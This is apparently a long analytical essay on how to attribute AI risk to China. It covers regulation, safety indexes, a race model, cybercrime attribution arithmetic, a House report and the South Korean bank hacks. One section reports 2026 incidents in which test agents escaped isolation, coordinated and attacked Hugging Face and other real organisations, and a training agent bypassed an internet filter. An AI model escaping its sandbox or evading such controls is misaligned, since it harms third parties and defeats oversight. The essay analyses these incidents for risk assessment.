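By February 2026, CAICT was extending its tests to frontier risks, and the standards committee TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. TC260 later published a 90-page report on agents. The report dealt mostly with problems such as leaked data but also proposed limits on what agents can do and ways for people to intervene, according to *AI Safety in China*'s *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that the internet regulator had warned about loss of control and that TC260 had issued version 3.0 of its safety framework.

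Chinese AI safety research has grown faster than the rules. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia database in which Chinese papers on AI safety rise from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. A count of papers doesn't show whether any company has changed how it works, and the companies' record is mixed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was also uneven elsewhere. DeepSeek also did not join a second round of domestic commitments.

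There are more encouraging signs from Z.ai. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes Z.ai's "billion-dollar interpretability bet". Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model. Even a billion yuan would exceed the company's 2025 revenue, so it would be useful to know how much Z.ai has spent.

China has an advantage in containment because its government can stop a company quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at a state academy, wants the law to let the central government suspend AI development that poses an existential risk. But officials can only stop development they know about. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, started in February 2025 as a network of existing organisations (Carnegie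 Endowment, 2025). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that responsibility is divided in both China and the United States. No single US institution is in charge of evaluating models or deciding whether companies may release them.

Much of this evidence comes from Concordia, which developed a risk framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and has reason to want foreigners to take Chinese safety work seriously. Its reporting is still useful, partly because it often includes unflattering details, such as CAICT's low ranking of loss of control.

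### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025, Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, got an F. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−.

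The grades only partly support the claim that Chinese developers are less careful. The three companies with the highest grades are American, but so are Meta and xAI, which did no better than Z.ai and DeepSeek. The estimate of extra risk from poor safety practice therefore depends heavily on the reference developer's grade. Compared with a developer like Anthropic, most of the industry has some extra risk, including part of the American industry, while Z.ai has almost none compared with a developer like Meta.

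Companies also score higher on the index for publishing their policies and governing themselves. The institute noted that both are less common in China, where companies face binding rules and depend less on voluntary ones. A Chinese company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would get a poor grade. The grade therefore mixes safety practice with openness. An analyst who lowered a company's safety practice score because of its D, then lowered it again for secrecy, would count some of the same evidence twice.

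Concordia AI runs an index of models instead of companies. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reported that the highest loss-of-control risk score had risen by 50% in a year. The GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk scores, while the scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in at least some areas. This comparison favours American companies, and it is more convincing because Concordia is a Chinese organisation. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

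CAICT has also published poor results for Chinese models. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. But most of the results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a hospital can't tell from them which models to avoid.

### Agents that broke out of tests

The best-documented cases of agents breaking out of tests in 2026 came from American companies. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

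METR, an American organisation that tests AI agents, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models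 after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These cases make it hard to argue that carelessness with agents is particular to China. They also show that a free press and independent courts don't guarantee quick detection. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and some of Anthropic's break-ins were months old when the company disclosed them.

But the cases can't show that American developers are worse, for the same reason that companies' reports of hacking can't be used to rank states. The number of published cases is roughly the number of tests, times the chance that an agent escapes, times the chance that someone notices the escape, times the chance that someone publishes it.

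| | Tests | Escape rate | Noticed | Published if noticed | Expected published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| Chinese companies, if less safe | 200 | 2% | 25% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Chinese companies, if safer | 200 | 0.5% | 25% | 10% | 0.025 |

In both Chinese rows, the public would most likely hear of no cases, although the escape rate is four times higher in one row than in the other.

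Capability also affects the escape rate. The American agents were better at cyberattacks than Chinese ones, so they could get through barriers that would have stopped weaker agents. A fair comparison would run Chinese and American agents of similar ability behind the same barrier. Scrutiny is also unequal, as it is for military AI. If a Chinese company's agents had attacked another Chinese company, it is far from clear that either company would have told anyone outside the government.

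### A model of the race

Competition may push developers in every country to take risks that none would take otherwise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how this could happen.

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

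Consider the case in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Against that, it accepts an extra ε/*n* risk of causing a disaster itself. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = μ / (*en*)

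The teams choose full safety if μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is at least *en*, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with more teams or more enmity and falls as μ increases.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. At that level, the second team has no reason to compete by taking greater risks. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% risk.

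The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2, which means the range of capabilities is twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams raise the risk throughout the table, and so does moving from no information to some. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can sometimes lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its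 own, but it can be lower when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk with two teams is 42% with public capabilities and 56% with private ones.

The model assumes that one team wins everything at once, every team feels the same enmity, and no team can make an agreement, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model does give a reason for caution about attributing race risk to one state. With two hostile teams and public capabilities, removing either team ends the race and eliminates the whole 42% risk. Attributing that risk to each team would therefore count it twice, as in the earlier example of two racing states.

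The teams are also companies rather than countries. If four of the five hostile teams are American and one is Chinese, removing the Chinese team lowers the risk only from 67% to 61%, because the four American companies still race each other. American companies probably fear a Chinese victory more than each other's, which would make China's effect larger. Estimating how much larger would require a version of the model with a separate enmity for each pair of teams.

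A company close behind the leader can raise the risk without being careless itself. For example, an American company might cut back on safety to stay ahead of a Chinese one, and its own AI might then cause a disaster. A reference developer with the same capability would put the same pressure on the American company, so this effect is part of the ordinary contribution. It is specific to China only to the extent that the Chinese government makes the race more hostile than a typical government would. Likewise, any extra risk from the American government's hostility would be specific to the United States.

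The claim in *Catalyzing Crisis* that countries slightly behind take the greatest risks also needs qualifying. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a race between two states for a risky technology. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

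People who argue about whether China or the United States should lead in AI often mix two questions. One is how likely humans are to permanently lose control to AI systems. The other is how good the future would be if they don't.

There is a serious argument that a Chinese lead could make AI takeover less likely. The Communist Party doesn't tolerate rival centres of power, so it has a strong motive to stop an AI it can't control, whatever it thinks about safety in general. It also has the power to halt a company. But a Chinese engineer who reports a problem to superiors may find that they don't want to hear it, and may be punished for telling the public. American engineers can go to the press, though the incidents of 2026 suggest that their companies don't always know what their AI agents are doing.

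The argument about a future without AI takeover is mostly about politics. A government with advanced AI could watch and coerce people on a scale that no police force has managed, and China has no independent courts or competitive elections to restrain its government. That is a strong reason for anyone who values political freedom to expect a worse future under Chinese leadership. It is less decisive than many Americans assume, because an elected president could also use advanced AI to stay in power.

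If a takeover has a value of 0 and the best possible future has a value of 1, the expected value of a lead is

(1 − chance of takeover) × value of the future without takeover

Suppose two people agree that the future without takeover is worth 0.7 under an American lead and 0.5 under a Chinese one, and that a Chinese lead would cut the chance of takeover by a quarter. The first thinks that chance is 20% under an American lead and so 15% under a Chinese one. The expected values are then 0.56 and 0.425, so an American lead is better. The second thinks the chances are 80% and 60%. The expected values are then 0.14 and 0.20, so a Chinese lead is better. They disagree about which country should lead only because they disagree about how dangerous AI is in general.

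Nobody has good evidence for any of these inputs. Essays on internet forums, such as *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, are personal judgements, and an analyst shouldn't treat their numbers as measurements. The part of the question about takeover concerns loss of control, but the part about repression and concentrated power needs a separate estimate. Otherwise, a dislike of the Chinese political system could influence the estimate of accident risk.

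### How well a society can absorb an accident

The damage from an accident also depends on where it happens. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way of measuring how well a country would withstand harm from advanced AI. They sort indicators into three groups:

- *Vulnerability* covers conditions that expose a society to harm, such as its dependence on digital services and the health of its population.
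- *Coping capacity* covers what helps in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services, stocks of medicines and cybersecurity professionals.
- *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Gandhi and colleagues ran an exploratory trial of the framework on Australia, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, while the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 4.6. About 30% of its businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. They didn't attempt an overall score, and they found the results hard to interpret because they had no standard for how resilient a country should be and no matching data for other countries.

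Some of their indicators conflict. Australia is in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. One entry is a B− that Claude apparently gave an Australian emergency plan for how well it matched a NATO standard. Much of the health data comes from the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first in 2019, before more than a million Americans died of COVID-19. Counting plans and laboratories may not show whether a government will use them well, and judging China by the number of its safety rules has the same weakness.

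The framework still helps separate one state's risk, because it shows that this risk depends partly on how well potential victims are defended. In the comparison of three worlds, a deadly cyberattack had an 8% chance with the reference developer and a 9% chance with the actual state. If better hospital defences everywhere halved both figures, the state-specific risk would fall from one percentage point to half a point, even though the state had changed nothing.

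Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but left it out because nobody has yet defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it. Drills could measure some of that capacity. An inspector could release a harmless test agent inside a company's network without warning and time how long the staff take to notice it, find every copy and shut it down. The same drill would work at companies in Beijing and San Francisco, and it would test containment without relying on what the companies choose to publish.

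## Combining the estimates and checking a published assessment

An analyst who has estimated each part of a state's AI risk still has to put the parts together. One pathway is enough to show how. Criminals download an open-weight model that a company in the state has published, and use it to break into the networks of hospitals and businesses. They make 1,000 serious attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $5 million. (These inputs are invented, as are the others in the worked examples below.)

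| What the criminals use | Attempts that succeed | Losses a year | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | $100 million | |
| The best free model from another country | 3% | $150 million | $50 million, from AI made elsewhere |
| An equally capable model that the reference developer published | 3.9% | $195 million | $45 million, the ordinary contribution |
| The state's model | 4% | $200 million | $5 million, the state-specific part |

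The background risk is $150 million, because criminals without the state's model would use the other free one. The state's model adds $50 million, but a typical developer's model would also have added $45 million of that. Half of the $200 million total is unrelated to AI.

### How much depends on the reference developer

The reference developer in the table publishes its weights. If it instead kept the model on its own servers, with filters that stopped criminals from getting any useful help, the criminals would use the other free model and succeed 3% of the time. The ordinary contribution would fall to zero, and the whole $50 million that the state's model adds would count as state-specific. Changing this one assumption about a hypothetical company would make the state-specific part ten times larger, even though the real criminals' behavior would be the same.

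Real filters sometimes fail. If the closed model raised the success rate to 3.2%, the ordinary contribution would be $10 million and the state-specific part would be $40 million.

The world would save $50 million if the state's model didn't exist, whichever reference developer is chosen. A government that wants to stop the state from building such models should compare that $50 million with the cost of stopping it. The state-specific part is the gain from persuading the state's companies to behave like the reference developer. That gain is $5 million if they only have to improve their safeguards to the usual standard, and $50 million if they have to keep the model closed.

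The next table changes the other inputs one at a time and goes back to a reference developer that publishes its weights.

| Input | Starting value | Values tried | Total losses | State-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, whichever model criminals use | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | $100m to $400m | $2.5m to $10m |
| Loss per success | $5m | $2m to $10m | $80m to $400m | $2m to $10m |
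| Success rate without AI | 2% | 1% to 2.5% | $200m | $5m |
| Success rate with the other free model | 3% | 2.5% to 3.5% | $200m | $5m |
| Success rate with the reference developer's model | 3.9% | 3.5% to 4.2% | $200m | $25m to −$10m |
| Success rate with the state's model | 4% | 3.8% to 4.5% | $190m to $225m | −$5m to $30m |
| Attempts a year with the state's model only | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1,200 | $200m to $240m | $5m to $45m |

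The total depends heavily on the number of attempts and the loss per success, but the state-specific part stays at 2.5% of the total. The success rate without AI affects only how much of the loss to attribute to AI in general. The other free model doesn't affect the state-specific part here, but it would have a large effect if the reference developer kept its weights private. The state-specific part would then be between $25 million and $75 million.

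Analysts could easily overlook the input in the last row if they assume the same number of attacks in each imagined world. A model that is free and runs on an ordinary computer might attract criminals who would not otherwise have attempted an attack. If it leads to 20% more attempts than the reference developer's model would have, the state-specific part rises to $45 million, even though the model's safeguards are no worse than before.

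The starting value of $5 million also depends on a difference too small to observe. A success rate of 4% instead of 3.9% means one more successful attack in every 1,000. An experimenter would need roughly 600,000 attempts with each model to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. At 1,000 attempts a year, that would take about 600 years. Laboratory tests can detect larger differences in how often models refuse, but someone then has to guess how many refusals it takes to prevent one break-in.

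Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty. If the number of attempts, the loss per success and the reference developer's success rate all vary across the ranges in the table, the state-specific part could be anything from −$40 million to $100 million, though those extremes are unlikely. One tool Touzet and colleagues list for handling this is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of combinations of inputs and counts how often each result occurs. They also criticize published attempts to quantify AI risk for tending to ignore links between probabilities. In this example, a model that succeeds more often would probably also attract more attempts, so the computer shouldn't draw the two inputs independently.

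### What goes wrong when pathways are added

Analysts can add expected losses from different pathways, even when the events are connected, as long as they don't count the same loss twice. But the sum may not show how bad a bad year would be. Suppose ten hospitals in a city each have a 10% chance of a break-in this year. If the break-ins are independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one and almost no chance of ten. If the only danger is a flaw in booking software that all ten use, there is a 10% chance of ten break-ins and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of break-ins is one in both cases. But if break-ins close all ten hospitals on the same day, the city can't send patients to another hospital, as it could if only one closed.

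Errors in separate estimates can also share a cause. An analyst who overrates a model's hacking ability will probably use the same mistaken figure for hospitals, banks and power stations. All three estimates will then be too high, and the errors won't cancel out when the estimates are added.

Double counting is hard to spot when one crime leads to another. Suppose a thief copies loan records from a bank, and a fraudster later uses them to trick customers over the phone. If the analyst includes $2 million of expected fraud in the cost of the break-in and counts it again in a separate pathway for phone fraud, the total is $2 million too high. Counting money only when somebody loses it would avoid this.

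Some harms have no common unit. Suppose a state's AI adds $5 million of cybercrime and 100 wrongful detentions. The total is $6 million if the analyst values each detention at $10,000, and $105 million if the value is $1 million. Most readers would learn more from the two separate figures. A total can also hide harm when effects have opposite signs. If a state's AI adds $5 million of harm to hospitals and removes $5 million of harm from banks, the total is zero even though the hospitals are worse off.

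A rare catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the total. A 0.01% chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, five times all the losses in the cyber example. Another analyst might put the chance at 0.001%, which gives $100 million. Nobody has the evidence to choose between those two probabilities, yet the choice would change the total more than years of work on the cybercrime estimate. It is better to report the catastrophe on its own line, with the reasons for thinking it possible.

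### When something other than a single number is better

For the cyber example, a range of −$40 million to $100 million is less misleading than a single figure of $5 million, because it shows that even the sign is uncertain. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use serve the same purpose. A critic who disputes a recorded assumption can change it and see how the estimate changes.

If a government has the money to deal with only one pathway at first, a ranking is enough to choose it. If one pathway costs between $20 million and $60 million and another between $1 million and $10 million, better estimates wouldn't change the order. If the ranges overlap a lot, the ranking is mostly a guess. A ranking also can't show whether dealing with even the top pathway is worth the money.

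Thresholds suit yes-or-no decisions. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They sketch a system for AI in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. A water company could apply a simple rule of this kind without knowing China's share of the risk. It could require a person's approval before any AI, from any country, changes the chlorine level.

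Sometimes every value in the range leads to the same decision. If preventing the release of the state's model would cost $100 million a year, the policy isn't worth it on this pathway alone, because the model adds between $25 million and $75 million, depending on how good the other free model is. The analyst then doesn't need to settle what a typical developer would have done.

### Questions to ask of an assessment

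Most published assessments contain no calculation to check, but a reader can still ask:

1. What is the harm, who suffers it, and over what period?
2. What would people have used if the state had built no advanced AI?
3. Would a typical developer with the same capability have acted differently?
4. Did the assessors examine other countries' models, or companies that use them, in the same way?
5. Does the evidence reach an actual harm, or does it stop at capability, popularity or intent?
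6. Do the assessors combine dangers that need different remedies?

The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report on Chinese AI models, published on 20 November 2026, is a good one to try these methods on. The chairmen behind it, both Republicans, are Andrew Garbarino of that committee and John Moolenaar of the House's select committee on China. Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

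### The House report's evidence

The committees investigated for seven months. They obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and saw some of the companies' internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, security executives and researchers. Garbarino and Moolenaar write that they began because they believed AI was following the pattern of Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and was then expensive to remove. They had a conclusion in mind from the start, which is normal for a congressional investigation but is a reason to look for evidence against that conclusion.

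The evidence is strongest on why companies choose Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though the committees didn't calculate what it costs a company to run a downloaded model on its own machines. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility".

The evidence on how widely Americans use the models is weaker. In August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because it misses copies that companies run privately. But the data also misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so 60% could be too high as an estimate for the whole country.

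None of the five main findings gives a probability or the size of a loss. Yeni Şafak reported that the committees also didn't establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies. This doesn't show that the models are safe, since three companies is a small sample and a hidden flaw might have no effect for years. All three companies use Chinese models, so even if one had suffered a leak, the committees would have had no similar company using only American models to compare it with.

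Besides warning about behaviour that ordinary tests miss, the committees say in their finding on security that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, which would be true of any country's open models. Uren calls the treatment of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system might have flaws that are hard to find. He is mostly right, though a government's power over a developer can make a deliberate flaw more likely even if no test can find it. To support that claim, the committees would need evidence of how Chinese agencies have used their power over software companies, and would have to ask the same about American agencies.

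DoorDash responded to the danger by treating a model's inputs and outputs as untrusted, checking each file's cryptographic hash, and adding several layers of guardrails. A file's hash changes if the file does, so the check shows whether anyone has altered the file since its developer published it, but it can't reveal a flaw that the developer put there. The guardrails might limit the damage from such a flaw, and they would do the same for an American model.

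Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". That risk could be a hidden flaw in the models, but it could equally be a future American ban. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also makes the rival Grok models. Cursor's decision is therefore poor evidence that anything is wrong with the Moonshot model on which it built its own.

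The chairmen also write that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their evidence is that Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3, matched an American model from five months earlier. That gap is only one month shorter than six, so it is little evidence that the old assumption is now far off.

The committees drew on the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI for their account of distillation, so the report doesn't independently confirm the charge, which Beijing had already rejected. They also say that American data-labelling companies sell training data to Chinese developers. If so, some of the capability that worries the committees comes from data that was bought from American companies rather than stolen.

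### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into systems at several large South Korean banks and other financial companies. Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar write that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model, and they call South Korea "an early warning".

That agrees with what CrowdStrike reported on 7 October. The tool, ARTEX, automates penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own network to find its weaknesses. It isn't itself an AI model, so it has to connect to one. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) says CrowdStrike found that the attacker mainly connected it to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. *China-based suspect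 in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, lists Claude itself among the models. Claude Code can evidently run other companies' models, so it is unclear how much of the work Anthropic's own model did. Anthropic and China's foreign ministry did not immediately comment.

CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It based this on the attacker's choice of ARTEX and use of prompts written in Chinese. The attacker had also asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about it. Police found that most of the 28 internet addresses they had linked to the attacks served to hide the attacker's tracks. None of this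 suggests that the Chinese government was involved.

The tool's origin is also weak evidence of the attacker's origin. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reported that Lim Jong-in, a security researcher at Korea University, warned against blaming China on the basis of a Chinese-language tool that anyone can download. In a separate case, according to HeadTopics' summary of a report by the security company AhnLab, South Korean police arrested people they accuse of stealing more than 8.2 million records from about 90 Korean companies, partly with ARTEX.

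AI probably did make a difference. Lim thought human hackers would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale, and these came within days. But poor defences also mattered. The attacker avoided the banks' core networks and attacked weaker systems, such as one that loan brokers used. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that regulators blamed weak authentication and companies that kept too much data. KB Kookmin Bank took almost 68 hours to notice the intruder. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) adds that the attacker probably tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches, a method that long predates modern AI.

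Two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected and blocked the attempts on their systems, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. If the attacker used the same tools and tried equally hard, the difference in outcome came from the banks. The article also reports that regulators found one attacker's internet address at all seven companies first affected. An analyst should therefore treat those breaches as a single campaign. Counting them as seven independent attacks would make such attackers seem more common than they are and a year with seven breaches seem less likely than it is.

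The later breaches may also not all be the work of the same person. By 3 November, 37 companies had reported 40 incidents and the loss of about 473,000 records, according to Segye Ilbo's *금융당국 “정보 유출 총 37개사에서 47만3000건…자금 탈취 10억원 발생*. VietTimes' *Ngành tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công mạng quy mô lớn*, which cites the news agency Yonhap, notes that there isn't enough information to say that ARTEX played a part in all of them. Investigators also found that 4.4 million attempts to probe financial systems came from North Korean addresses. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*, a Korean official thought that outsiders had most likely hacked North Korea first and then used its addresses.

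The cost is hard to state even in dollars. Thieves took about 1 billion won, or $750,000, mostly from small payment, lending and cryptocurrency companies. That averages less than $20,000 per incident, far below the $5 million in the worked example, though it leaves out the cost of repairs and any later fraud. The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026) also linked the breaches to a fall of more than 20 trillion won, or $15 billion, in the five largest banks' demand deposits over 11 days. Adding that to the stolen money would multiply the total by about 20,000, but customers who move their savings haven't lost them, and some would have moved money anyway.

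The case is good evidence that criminals use AI, including Chinese models, against banks. It is much weaker evidence of how much of the harm is due to China. The attacker was already using Grok for part of the work, and could have connected ARTEX to an American model instead of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model might have been cheaper or refused less often, in which case switching would have made the attack more expensive or more difficult, but nobody has measured by how much. It is also unclear whether the attacker downloaded the model or used it online. If the attacker used it online, the open release made no difference to this crime.

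### Three dangers that need different remedies

The House report combines at least three dangers: American companies may come to depend on Chinese models, the models may contain hidden flaws, and criminals may use them. South Korea is an example of only the third, and banning Chinese models from American government systems would do little about criminal use.

The risks from dependence and criminal misuse can move in opposite directions. The chairmen note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would hurt American companies that had come to rely on getting the next version, but it would also make that version harder for criminals to get. An assessor who reports one overall "risk from Chinese AI" can't say whether such a restriction would raise or lower it.

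The report's main positive proposal, a national programme to build competitive American open-weight models, has the same problem. Uren considers it the best idea in the report, and it could well reduce dependence. But the chairmen warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars, and an open American model would probably be almost as easy to alter. In the worked example, suppose an American company publishes a free model that lets criminals succeed 3.9% of the time. The Chinese model would then add only $5 million to the risk instead of $50 million, but hospitals and businesses would still lose $200 million a year.

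Two less prominent recommendations would do more to separate the dangers. The chairmen want CISA to coordinate reports of cyber incidents that involve AI, and an independent board to investigate the serious ones. If the board recorded every model that attackers tried, American or Chinese, and what the attackers did when a model refused, analysts could start to replace the invented success rates with real ones.
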